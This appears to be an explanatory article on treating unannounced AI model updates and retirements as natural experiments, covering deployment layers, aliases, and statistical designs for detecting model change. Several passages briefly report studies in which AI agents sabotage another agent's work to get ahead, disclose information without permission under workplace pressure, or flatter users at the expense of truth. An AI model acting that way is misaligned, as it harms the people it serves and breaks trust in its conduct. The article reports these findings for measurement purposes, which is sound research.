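# Unannounced AI model updates and retirements as natural experiments on deployed behavior

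## What changes when a provider updates or retires a model?

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a large amount of it. Most firms that use one rent it from the company that runs it. Suppose an insurer uses a rented model for its claims assistant. On Monday, the assistant tells a customer with a burst pipe which form to send. On Tuesday, although the insurer has changed nothing, the assistant gives another customer with a burst pipe four paragraphs of sympathy and doesn't mention the form.

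The provider is the company that runs the model, and the insurer is a deployer, which builds a product on a model that the provider can change. The model is only one part of the system that answered the customer, and the provider can change most of the other parts without changing the model. The insurer's engineers will probably conclude that the provider changed the model, and they may be right, but it could have changed another part instead.

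In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) report that a database function written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, while results from the newer Sonnet 4.5 held steady. They suspected a hidden change to the provider's infrastructure, but with only three to five runs per prompt, chance explains the failure about as well. They list ordinary randomness among the possible causes of such shifts, along with new weights, new safety policies and changes in the serving system.

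### The layers of a deployed system

The bottom layer is the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns input into probabilities for the next piece of text. Providers set them in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a vast number of examples, which takes large amounts of computing power and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. Post-training then turns it into a useful one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its post-training process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model first learns from ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, it then writes its own responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an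 answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. How much each signal counts shapes the model's behavior.

Most updates redo only the post-training. OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in about a year, each with new post-training. When the Chinese provider DeepSeek replaced the preview of its V4-Flash model in July 2026, it kept the architecture and size and redid only the post-training, according to DeepSeek's *Change Log*. This raised the model's scores on agent tasks far above those of the preview of V4-Pro, the other model in the family. More generally, capability gains increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the international report. One exception is DeepSeek's V3.1 model, which the company pre-trained on a further 840 billion tokens (the word fragments that models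 read and write) and gave a new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into those fragments.

Even an update confined to the weights is rarely a single change. OpenAI says that it often tests many minor training adjustments separately and then combines them in one model. Weights can also change without training. A company that serves a model may compress it by storing each number with fewer digits, which saves memory and money. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the hosting company Together AI served one of OpenAI's openly released models in a four-bit format, while a competitor, Groq, served the same model at a precision it did not disclose. The paper did not measure whether the model's answers differed between the two hosts.

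Serving software runs the model's weights, spreading requests over machines, doing the arithmetic and picking the words. The weights yield only probabilities, and the software draws words from them, a step called sampling, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. Differences in how chips round numbers can also change which word is picked when two are nearly tied. A fault in this software can make answers worse even when the weights are good. OpenAI's *Changelog* reports that in September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the company fixed a bug in image encoding, the step that converts a picture into something the model can take in. The bug had degraded both models' understanding of images, so image tests run in those three days reflected the bug as well as the models. OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

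Abraham and Bucknall call the next layer the system layer. It includes the system prompt (instructions that the provider or deployer places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight), safety filters, memory, search and other tools, the routing that decides which model gets a request, and the reasoning effort, which is how much the model reasons before it answers. DeepSeek showed this layer unusually clearly in November 2026, when it opened the components of its own chat app to outside developers. One is an optional safety check that reviews the model's input and output and returns a refusal marker if it finds a risk. A customer who sees that refusal may well blame the model, though a separate check produced it. Memory can also change. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI changed a default in its service for building agents so that context compaction, which condenses a long session's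 history, now happens in the background while the agent works.

The interface is the set of controls that a provider offers through its API, the channel by which a deployer's software sends requests to a model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature, the setting that controls how random sampling is. Anthropic went further in October and removed temperature and two related settings from the new version of its API, so a request containing them returns an error. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* recommends using prompts to steer the model instead. A deployer that had kept the temperature low to get consistent answers therefore changes its sampling whenever it moves to such a model, regardless of the new weights.

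The deployer controls the last layer, which consists of its prompts, tools, documents and targets. The provider can still force changes here. OpenAI, for example, set November 30, 2026 as the end date for reusable prompt objects, which are prompts that deployers had stored on its platform, and told them to move the text into their own code. The insurer may also have spent months adjusting its prompt until fewer customers asked for a human, in which case that target is part of what shapes the assistant's behavior. Customers affect its behavior too, because they ask different questions after events such as a storm.

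The deployment context is everything around the weights, from serving software to users. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights behind a given model ID stay fixed, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change. It says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if behavior shifts on a previously stable ID. Anthropic gives no figures, and outsiders cannot check the claim. If it is true, a customer who has fixed the version and sees behavior change would usually be wrong to assume first that the model itself had changed.

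### One name, several models

The model name that the insurer's software sends determines whether the version is fixed. A snapshot is a model version that the provider says will not change. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version, so the model can change without any change to the deployer's code. The format of a name does not reliably indicate which kind it is. Anthropic's `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias, but `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same format, is a fixed snapshot because the company changed its naming scheme in between.

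DeepSeek's name `deepseek-chat` shows how far an alias can travel. Between May 2024 and April 2026 it led to eleven successive models.

| Date of change | Model behind `deepseek-chat` | Behavior that DeepSeek's log entry describes |
|---|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | V2-0517 | Better instruction following and data formatting |
| June 28, 2024 | V2-0628 | Better reasoning, coding and role-play |
| Sept 5, 2024 | V2.5 | Merged with the coding model; better writing |
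| Dec 10, 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Better mathematics, coding and writing |
| Dec 26, 2024 | V3 | None |
| March 24, 2025 | V3-0324 | Better reasoning; new Chinese writing style |
| Aug 21, 2025 | V3.1 | Better at agent tasks |
| Sept 22, 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
| Sept 29, 2025 | V3.2-Exp | None |
| Dec 1, 2025 | V3.2 | None |
| April 24, 2026 | V4-Flash, without thinking | None |

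Someone who compared `deepseek-chat` at the start of December 2024 with `deepseek-chat` in January 2025 would have been comparing models two replacements apart. Those replacements came sixteen days apart, and in September 2025 two more came a week apart. From V3.1 onward, `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-reasoner` led to the same model, with thinking mode off and on respectively.

The earliest entry also combines a model change with a change outside the model. DeepSeek reported that the new model raised the share of usable output in JSON, a strict data format, from 78 to 85 percent on an internal test. Regular expressions, which are text-matching rules outside the model, then raised it to 97 percent, accounting for 12 of the 19 percentage points gained.

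DeepSeek planned to end the name on July 24, 2026. Anthropic warns firms against relying on aliases when they run its coding tool, Claude Code, through another company's cloud. The aliases move to the latest model, and Anthropic says the tool will "break silently" for users whose accounts lack access to it.

### Silent updates, thin announcements and retirements

The log gives a date and a version name for each of those eleven replacements, so none was secret. DeepSeek also emailed developers about V3.1 (*Important Update*, 2025), but the email is dated a day after the logged change and describes the upgrade as complete. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects behavior and that nobody has publicly tied to a named version and a date. They apply this definition to every layer, so an undisclosed change to a safety filter counts even if the weights stay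 the same.

A different problem arises when a provider announces an update but doesn't describe its effect on behavior. Four of the eleven log entries give a name and a date and refer the reader elsewhere for the rest. The other seven mostly list improvements, and none of the eleven mentions refusals or flattery, which a deployer with worried customers might care about more than a mathematics score. An outside observer then has a date to divide "before" from "after", which an unannounced update doesn't provide, but still has to guess what to test.

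Some updates are only partly disclosed. OpenAI uses the name `chat-latest` for the newest model in ChatGPT, and pointed it to new versions on August 6 and October 7, 2026. Both notices are dated, but neither names the version or describes its behavior. OpenAI calls `chat-latest` a snapshot, though it works as an alias. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update without proactively announcing it, withdrew it within days, and later conceded that the release notes had said too little.

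Deprecation is the notice that a model will be withdrawn from service, and retirement is the withdrawal itself. OpenAI, which calls retirement a shutdown, promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, but may give only two weeks for previews. However, it gave notice for GPT-4.1 on October 14, 2026, three months before the shutdown date. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice for publicly released models and has historically deprecated most of them about a year after release.

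Pinning a model version only postpones the change. OpenAI will shut down the alias `gpt-5` and the dated snapshot behind it on the same day, December 11, 2026, and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. A deployer that stays on the snapshot until then will get all the differences between the two models at once, instead of the series of smaller changes it would get on a frequently updated alias.

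Providers also differ in what happens after a model's retirement date. At Anthropic, requests to a retired model fail. When DeepSeek retired V4-Flash in September 2026, it kept the old name working for the time being and routed requests to V4.1-Flash. A deployer that missed Anthropic's notice therefore has an obvious outage, while one that missed DeepSeek's has a new model under the old name, which looks to the deployer just like an unannounced update. A model also doesn't always disappear from every platform at once. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service listed it until September 10, 143 days longer.

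### Why it matters which layer changed

Suppose an insurer's assistant starts telling customers that their policies do not cover damage that they do cover. Replacing the model should help if the fault is in its weights. But the fault may be in how the insurer deployed it, for instance in a prompt tuned to keep payouts low. The next model may then make the same false claims, and may make them more reliably if it follows instructions better.

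The two can also overlap. OpenAI's reward signals include whether users like an answer, so a commercial incentive can shape the weights during post-training. A replacement model trained on the same signals could have the same fault, even though the fault was in the old model's weights.

Providers seldom let outsiders test the layers of a system separately to see which one causes a behavior. But each update or retirement changes some layers and leaves others in place. Because the provider makes the change for reasons unrelated to the insurer's question, it creates what social scientists call a natural experiment, in which an observer can compare outcomes with and without the change. If the false denials stop when only the weights change, the insurer has reason to suspect the weights. If they continue under a new model with the same prompt and the same target, it has reason to check its own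 instructions.

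## What must a before-and-after comparison show before the model can be blamed?

Suppose the insurer's assistant wrongly denies cover in 12 percent of its conversations, and the figure falls to 5 percent after the provider updates the model. The old weights may have caused the extra errors, but the rate could also have fallen because a flood ended that week and the hardest claims stopped coming in, or because the provider changed a safety filter on the same day. Public health researchers face the same problem when a government changes a law for everyone at once, and their methods also apply to model updates.

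### The conditions for a natural experiment

Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, define a natural experiment as an event outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups with more and less exposure to it. The event can be the withdrawal of a service, so the definition covers model retirements too. Stricter definitions also require "as-if random" exposure, meaning that whatever decided who got the change, and when, was unrelated to the outcome.

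Experts find as-if randomness hard to judge. For *Natural experiments for the evaluation of place-based public health interventions*, reviewers read 366 studies and thought it likely or probable in 42 percent of them, but when 12 of the reviewers rated the same 20 studies, they agreed poorly. So it is more useful to ask how a comparison around a particular update could mislead than whether the update counts as a natural experiment. Three conditions matter most.

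The timing of the update should be unrelated to the behavior under study. A small deployer usually meets this condition, because providers don't schedule updates around one insurer's complaints. The condition fails when the provider updates the model because of the behavior. If it ships a fix after an unusually bad week, the next week would probably have been better anyway, since extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean). The condition can also fail when the deployer picks the date, for instance by moving to a new model in a quiet month.

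Nothing else that affects the behavior should change at the same time as the model. Provider updates usually break this condition. OpenAI combines many training adjustments in one model, and Anthropic has tuned Claude Code's prompts for a model it had not yet released.

The analysis should also include a comparable group that didn't get the change. Updates usually fail this condition too, because most providers switch everyone who uses an alias at once. Such a group exists if the provider rolls the update out in phases or if some deployers have pinned the old snapshot. It can also exist after a retirement. For example, deployers using Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's cloud could have served as the comparison for those who lost it on Anthropic's API.

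### Before and after

The simplest design subtracts the rate before the update from the rate after it. For the insurer, that gives 5 − 12 = −7 percentage points. Because the design compares the insurer's system with itself, the system's fixed features, such as the kinds of policy it sells, can't explain the difference. But as *Natural Experiments* (Craig, Katikireddi and colleagues, 2017) points out, the design assumes that the outcome changed only because of the event.

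Sometimes that assumption is believable. Craig and Katikireddi's review describes Sri Lanka's 1995 ban on importing the pesticides commonly used in suicides, after which the rate of suicide by self-poisoning fell by half. The fall was large and came soon after the ban. Researchers also found that suicides by other methods offset little of the decrease, and that neither changes in how deaths were recorded nor wider economic and political trends could explain it.

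A longer record makes the comparison stronger. If false denials were already falling by a point a week, a further fall of one point in the week of the update is no evidence that the update had an effect. With many measurements before and after the update, an analyst can estimate the earlier trend and look for a break in it. This method, called interrupted time series, still can't separate the effect of the update from the effect of something else that happened on the same day.

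### Adding a concurrent control

A concurrent control is a comparable system, observed over the same period, that didn't receive the change. Suppose the insurer has a sister company that sells the same policies through the same assistant but has pinned the old snapshot. Its false denials fell too, from 12 to 9 percent. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the control's change from the updated system's change:

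(5 − 12) − (9 − 12) = −7 − (−3) = −4 points

Three of the seven points would probably have gone without the update, so the update gets credit for four.

But each of the four percentages comes from a sample, and their errors add up. For a rate *p* measured in *n* conversations, the sampling variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the four variances, and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. With 400 conversations for each company in each period, the interval runs from about −9.7 to +1.7 points, so the update may have helped a lot or done slight harm. With 4,000, the interval runs from about −5.8 to −2.2, which makes "no effect" a poor explanation.

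Without the control, the same 400 conversations per cell give an interval of about −10.8 to −3.2 for the insurer's seven-point fall, which seems conclusive. This interval is narrower because it leaves out the control's sampling error, but it only tests whether the insurer's rate fell at all. With the control included, the two companies would need about 1,700 conversations per cell to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true four-point effect. That figure assumes the conversations are independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if a few customers come back ten times each with the same complaint.

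The design rules out anything that would have moved both systems equally, such as a storm that hit all their customers. It assumes that the two would have followed the same trend without the update. That assumption fails if the mix of customers changes at only one company, or if the sister company rewrites its prompt that week. The result can also depend on whether the change is measured in points or in proportion. Suppose the control had fallen from 24 to 18 percent. If the insurer should have fallen by the same six points, its expected rate is 6 percent, and the update removed only one point. If it should have fallen by the same proportion, a quarter, its expected rate is 9 percent, and the update removed four points. The safest control starts near the same level and has a similar earlier trend.

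*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) applied the method to the launch of an AI tool in the United States, Great Britain and Canada. The researchers used Australia as the control after checking that the wording and success of its petitions had followed similar trends before the launch.

Controls also help when the cause of a shift is unknown. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put the same questions to many models for months and found abrupt, lasting shifts in the answers. The shift on October 2 appeared only in GPT-4o and coincided with a known switch from its May version to its August version. On September 3, several Claude and GPT models shifted together, though Gemini 1.0 Pro did not, and the researchers couldn't find the cause. Two competing companies are unlikely to have made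 the same change on the same day, so something common to those models' tests is a more plausible first explanation than a change to the weights. Anyone following GPT-4o alone would have seen two similar jumps and might have blamed the model for both.

The control can even be the same model accessed another way. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, found that the credibility score xAI's Grok gave a pseudo-scientific claim rose from 33.2 to 71.0 on the web but stayed at 24.8 through the API, which suggests that something changed on the web side.

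### Taking the change away again

A reversal adds a third period, after the provider withdraws the update. Suppose false denials rise from 5 to 12 percent with an update and fall to 6 percent after the rollback. A reasonable estimate of the effect is the middle figure minus the average of the other two, 12 − (5 + 6)/2 = 6.5 percentage points. If the periods are equally long and the rate was drifting steadily for unrelated reasons, this calculation cancels the drift. A reversal also makes coincidence less plausible, because another cause would have had to begin around the time of the update and end around the time of the rollback.

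A rollback usually removes everything that came with the update, so it can't show which part caused the problem. Providers also tend to withdraw an update when complaints peak, and complaints often ease somewhat after a peak anyway, so the rollback may not explain all of the drop.

If the behavior doesn't return to its old level, the result is ambiguous, because either the update didn't cause the change or its effects outlasted it. An assistant with memory can carry notes from the bad period into the next one, and customers who learned to distrust it may keep phrasing their questions defensively. A deployer with access to both versions can avoid most of these problems by running a randomized experiment that assigns each new conversation to the old or the new model.

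### Crossing the model with its context

None of these designs separates the weights from the deployment context if both changed. For that, an observer needs a two-by-two comparison, which measures the behavior in all four combinations:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| **Old context** | A | B |
| **New context** | C | D |

Three quantities follow from the four measurements:

- The model effect in the old context is B − A.
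- The context effect with the old model is C − A.
- The interaction is D − B − C + A, the part of the total change that appears only when both are new.

They add up to the total change, D − A. Difference-in-differences uses the same arithmetic as the interaction, with company and period in place of model and context. If the interaction is zero, swapping the model has the same effect in either context, and it makes sense to say how much of the change came from the model and how much from the context. If the interaction is large, that split depends on a choice the data can't determine.

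Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, provide all four cells. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator, and randomly gave them OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic prompt rewriting. Later they ran the prompts from the DALL-E 2 group and from the DALL-E 3 group without rewriting through both models. They did all these reruns in the same period, so that drift in either model couldn't distort the comparison. The outcome was a similarity score between the generated image and the target. Relative to old prompts on the old model, the changes were:

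| | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts written for DALL-E 2** | 0 | +0.0084 |
| **Prompts written for DALL-E 3** | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The interaction is 0.0164 − 0.0084 − 0.0020 = 0.0060, more than a third of the total. Jahani and Manning's team attributed about half the gain (51 percent) to the model. That is right if the model changes first and the prompts follow, as happens when a provider updates a service and its users then adapt. If the prompts change first, they add only 0.0020, and the model then adds the remaining 0.0144, or 88 percent. Averaging the two orders gives about 70 percent, but averaging is only a convention, and its result is no more the true share than the other two. The 0.0020 is also statistically indistinguishable from zero, so all of these percentages are less exact than they look.

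In the group with automatic rewriting, GPT-4 reworded people's prompts without their knowledge before the prompts reached DALL-E 3. The rewording erased 58 percent of the improvement over DALL-E 2. A user who saw only the pictures could easily have concluded that the image model was worse.

When a behavior needs both causes, responsibility for it can't be divided into shares that add up to 100 percent. Vineis and Kriebel (2006), in *Causal models in epidemiology*, give the example of an inherited enzyme deficiency that causes no symptoms until the person eats fava beans, which then cause severe anemia. The beans don't have this effect on people without the deficiency. Removing either cause prevents all the cases, so each is responsible for 100 percent of them. *The causal pie model* makes the same point with household lights, which need a bulb, a wire, a switch, a grid and a power source.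 Each of the five is fully responsible for the light, so their shares add up to 500 percent.

Some misconduct by AI agents has more than one cause. The experiments in *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) gave agents an opportunity to get ahead by harming another agent's work. The violations came from a combination of conditions, including a reward for outdoing the other agent and a single action that turned the other agent's lead into their own. No condition was enough alone. Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models committed no violations in the same setting, so the setting and the choice of model can both be called causes of the misconduct.

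An interaction can also reverse the direction of an effect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models with and without scaffolds, the programs that give a model its prompts and tools and organize its work. One scaffold, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, this scaffold lowered the share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 points for Meta's Llama 4. The average change across the models with sycophancy data was 0.4 points, which would have made the scaffold look harmless to anyone who saw only the average. A deployer moving from Llama 4 to Opus 4.6 would gain 35.6 points less inside that scaffold than outside it.

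The context can also contain several influences whose effects may not simply add up. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) varied the organizational pressures on agents in simulated workplaces. Agents disclosed information without permission in 16.5 percent of cases with no pressure, 60.1 percent with two pressures, and 50.3 percent with three. Going by these averages, a deployer that removed one of three pressures might see more unauthorized disclosure, and would be wrong to conclude that the removed pressure had been harmless.

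Public leaderboards include many models and scaffolds, but they can't easily replace the four-cell test for estimating the share due to each. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) used a statistical model to analyze 166 runs of a coding benchmark, and attributed 53 percent of the variation in ability to the language model and 38 percent to the scaffold. But 93 of the 111 language models appeared in only one scaffold, so for most of them the data could hardly separate the two effects. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds were crossed, the language model's share rose to 81 percent, with a wide interval of 54 to 93 percent.

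Those shares don't carry over to other comparisons. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, changing the scaffold around one model added 11.0 points, while changing the model inside a scaffold added 5.1 to 6.0. These results can differ without contradiction because a share of variation depends on which models and scaffolds are in the sample. Definitions also differ. The "harness share" in *MedicalHarness* (2026) attributes the whole interaction between model and scaffold to the scaffold, which is a choice of definition.

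The insurer needs to know whether the false denials would stop if it changed the model but kept its prompt, and whether they would stop if it changed the prompt but kept the model. Both questions have definite answers, and both answers may be yes. The insurer doesn't need to work out what share of the blame belongs to the model and what share to the prompt.

### Confounds that a good design can miss

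A confound is anything else that could have produced the observed difference. When a provider changes several things at once, even a well-controlled estimate measures their combined effect. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview of the next version. The share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 percent, and the share containing equations rose from 5.2 to 11.1 percent. If the insurer's reviewers trust tables more than paragraphs, they may report better judgment when only the formatting has improved.

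The mix of requests a model receives also changes. Suppose the assistant wrongly denies 4 percent of burst-pipe claims and 20 percent of flood claims. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate of wrongful denials is 12 percent. If the floods end and only one claim in 16 is a flood claim, the rate drops to 5 percent. This would account for the entire fall in the insurer's example without any change to the model.

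Some of the shift may come from the update itself. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) looked at 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and found a significant difference in how varied their wording was just before and just after the switch. These people had chosen to switch, so they may also have differed from those who stayed with GPT-3.5.

Replaying the same stored messages to both versions removes this problem, but it can't show how a customer would have reacted to a different answer, so it misses faults that develop over a conversation. An easy check on live traffic is to compare new customers' opening messages before and after the update. They write these before the assistant has said anything, so a change in the messages means the traffic has changed.

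News of a model update could also increase complaints by itself, because customers who would have ignored an odd answer may now report it. Public health researchers call it a signalling effect when debate about a policy changes behavior in this way. The 2025 guidance by Craig and colleagues cites a study that tested this as a possible reason why sales of sugary drinks fell in Barbados after a tax. In this respect, an unannounced update makes a better experiment than an announced one. For either kind, the insurer should score a random sample of conversations rather than rely on the ones that customers report.

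The way answers are measured may change too. Many firms use a language model to grade the assistant's answers, and if they call the grader through an alias, the provider can replace it without their noticing. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the grader's severity shifted in all five version changes it examined. A firm can address this by keeping the old conversations and regrading them, mixed with the new ones, using a single fixed grader. Even a fixed scoring rule can mislead. Gringras found that a simple keyword test for refusals would have changed the conclusion in four of five cases, sometimes reversing it.

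In their 2017 review, Craig and colleagues recommend two further checks that can catch confounds nobody has thought of. One is to run the same analysis on dates when no update occurred. If four-point "effects" also turn up in ordinary weeks, a four-point change in the week of the update is little evidence that the update caused it. The other is to measure something the update shouldn't affect. If complaints about the insurer's payment page also fell that week, the cause probably lies outside the model.

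### A platform that replaced its model in mid-study

A trial at Google Labs shows how easily a before-and-after comparison could mislead, even with excellent data. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (Zhang, Bui et al., 2026) studied a product that turns written requests into screens for apps and websites. The trial tested a planning step that proposes several visual styles before the agent writes any code. After a short ramp-up, the researchers randomly gave the step to 10 percent of users and kept another 10 percent without it as a control. The trial ran for 54 days and covered 3.39 million tasks.

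Midway through, the platform upgraded its generator for everyone. In the control group, which never had the planning step, the figures moved a great deal:

| Control group | Before upgrade | After upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Server errors | 1.303% | 0.328% |
| Tasks finished within 60 seconds | 47.41% | 53.20% |
| Tasks finished within 100 seconds | 73.73% | 71.36% |
| Tasks longer than 180 seconds | 6.10% | 10.06% |
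| Correction rate | 39.78% | 37.57% |
| Code exports per screen | 0.99% | 1.61% |
| Thumbs-down ratings per 1,000 screens | 0.270 | 0.171 |

Most of these results look like a clear success for the new model, although more tasks became very slow. But Zhang and colleagues don't attribute the jumps to the upgrade, because traffic and seasonality also change over time. Their control group can't isolate the upgrade's effect because it was designed to test only the planning step and received the upgrade too. To measure that effect, they would have had to keep some users on the old generator.

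Their own figures support the caution. In the control group, the number of screens per task fell from about 1.66 to 1.16, so either users were asking for different things or the system was handling their requests differently. This drop alone changes every per-screen rate. Thumbs-down ratings fell by 37 percent per screen but by 56 percent per task, and the data give no basis for treating either figure as the correct measure of improvement.

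The upgrade changed the routing along with the model, so even a perfect estimate wouldn't have isolated the effect of the new weights. Before the upgrade, the default mode used a fast model for most steps and a larger one for certain design and editing steps. Afterward, it used a single newer fast model for every step.

The trial did have a proper control for the planning step. Over the whole study, the step raised server errors slightly, from 0.762 to 0.799 percent, and barely changed how often users asked for corrections. If the team had launched the step for everyone on the day of the upgrade, server errors would have fallen from 1.303 to roughly 0.38 percent, and the step would have seemed to prevent most of them when it was actually causing a few more.

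### What each result supports

The results in the table are reliable only if the samples were large enough to rule out chance and the grader stayed the same.

| Result | What it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior changes after an update, with no control | Something in the service or its use changed | New traffic, another provider change, a change by the deployer |
| The updated system changes and a comparable control doesn't | The update, as a bundle, had an effect | Any layer in the bundle, or an event that affected only one system |
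| Both systems change by the same amount | A cause common to both | A hidden change that reached both systems |
| Behavior changes with the update and returns after a rollback | The withdrawn bundle had an effect | Any part of the bundle; complaints that would have eased anyway |
| Behavior doesn't return after a rollback | Nothing definite | Another cause, or lasting traces in memory or in users' habits |
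| Only the weights differ, the inputs are the same, and behavior differs | The weights matter in that context | No difference, or the opposite one, in another context |
| Only the context differs, the model is the same, and behavior differs | The context matters for that model | No difference, or the opposite one, with another model |
| The fault persists under a new model in the same context | The context is a suspect | Both models learned the same fault in training |
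| The fault appears in only one of the four combinations of model and context | That model and that context cause it jointly | Changing either could stop it, so neither has a unique share of the blame |

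## How can outsiders tell that a deployed model changed?

When an update is unannounced, the insurer has to work out its date from the assistant's answers alone before it can compare anything.

The obvious method is to ask the same questions every day and compare the answers. Suppose the insurer sends its assistant 100 fixed questions each morning, and on Thursday nine of the answers differ in substance from Wednesday's. Sampling alone changes some answers, so the insurer needs to know how many would differ if the model hadn't changed. It can find out by asking all 100 questions twice on the same morning. This is a null test, a comparison in which the true difference is zero.

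How often an unchanged model's answers vary depends on the model and the task. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that in Chen, Zaharia and Zou's 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions, repeated runs of the same version gave different answers 2.8 percent of the time in one case and 7.0 percent in another. At 7 percent, the insurer should expect about seven changed answers on a morning when the model hasn't changed, and anywhere from two to twelve would be normal. At 2.8 percent, nine or more would occur by chance on fewer than one morning in 400.

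Detecting a change in a rare fault takes far more questions. Kaplan calculates that a tester needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to have an 80 percent chance of telling a misbehavior rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent. A change of that size would more than double the number of customers affected, but the insurer would almost certainly miss it with its 100 questions.

Chishti and colleagues suggest sorting test questions by what the deployer must preserve and giving each group its own threshold. A firm that generates code might require 95 percent of its database functions to pass their tests, all of its JSON to be valid, and none of its code to fail a security check. In their small manual trial of Claude models, results for database and login code stayed mostly steady from one model to the next, while results for JSON tasks changed a good deal, a difference that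 a single average would have hidden.

### Comparing two samples of answers

Counting changed answers works for short replies but not for a four-paragraph letter, because almost every letter differs from the last in some way. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead tests whether two batches of answers could have come from the same source.

The tester picks some prompts and collects several answers to each, once from a reference (a trusted copy of the model, or the same service at an earlier date) and once from the service under test. A similarity score then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt. The score that worked best lines up two answers and counts the positions at which they have the same character or token. The distance between the batches is

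D = (average similarity within batch 1) + (average similarity within batch 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

Statisticians call this the maximum mean discrepancy. If both batches come from the same source, answers resemble those in the other batch as much as those in their own, and D is about zero. If the model has changed, answers tend to resemble their own batch more, and D rises.

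Chance will also push D above zero sometimes. A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a D as large as the one observed. The tester pools all the answers, randomly splits them into two new batches, recalculates D, and repeats this about a thousand times. If only 1 percent of the splits give a D that large, chance is a poor explanation.

The test is easier to follow with a simpler measure, such as how many answers begin with "Please." Suppose eight of ten do on Monday and three of ten do on Friday. About 7 percent of random shuffles of those 20 answers between the two days produce a gap at least as wide, so the difference is weak evidence of a change. With 20 answers on each day and the same proportions, only about 0.4 percent of shuffles produce a gap that wide.

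In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. Their test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model with a median power of 77.4 percent, so it caught the typical change about three times in four. It did much worse when the only difference was whether the computer stored each number with 16 or 32 bits. It detected 42 steps of extra training more than half the time, even when the training was on code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The insurer therefore doesn't have to guess an update's subject in order to detect it.

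In the summer of 2024, the team then audited 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which one company serves one model) at nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of those models, so the team could use them as a trusted reference. Eleven of the 31 endpoints gave answers that differed from the reference, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On one set of prompts, its version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from the reference about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, and the code is public, so others can repeat the audit.

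A large distance between two endpoints doesn't always mean that one gives worse answers. Across pairs of endpoints, distance explained about 39 percent of the variation in the difference between their scores on a coding test. Two services can be far apart because they fail the same task in different ways, even though neither gives a useful answer.

Outsiders don't have the weights of a closed model such as GPT or Claude, so they have to compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. An insurer that starts collecting answers after the first complaint therefore has no earlier answers to compare them with. Outsiders also can't use methods that need a local copy of the model, such as one described in *DiFR* (2025) that checks each answer against about 100 answers from the copy. The same kind of distance can also track actions, and *AgentProv* (2026) applies it to an agent's choice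 of tools.

### Tracking the probabilities behind a single token

Each answer gives little information about a model because it shows only the words that happened to be sampled. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to them. If a token's probability falls from 50 to 45 percent, its log probability falls from −0.69 to −0.80. A few requests may be enough to detect a shift that would take hundreds of sampled answers to notice.

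Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and ask for a single token in return, along with the log probabilities of the top five to twenty candidates. These numbers wobble even when the model is unchanged, because the server processes each request alongside other people's and may send it to different hardware. So the researchers repeat the request, average each token's log probability over the repeats, and compare the averages from two periods:

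S = (1/n) × Σ |average for token *i* in period 1 − average for token *i* in period 2|

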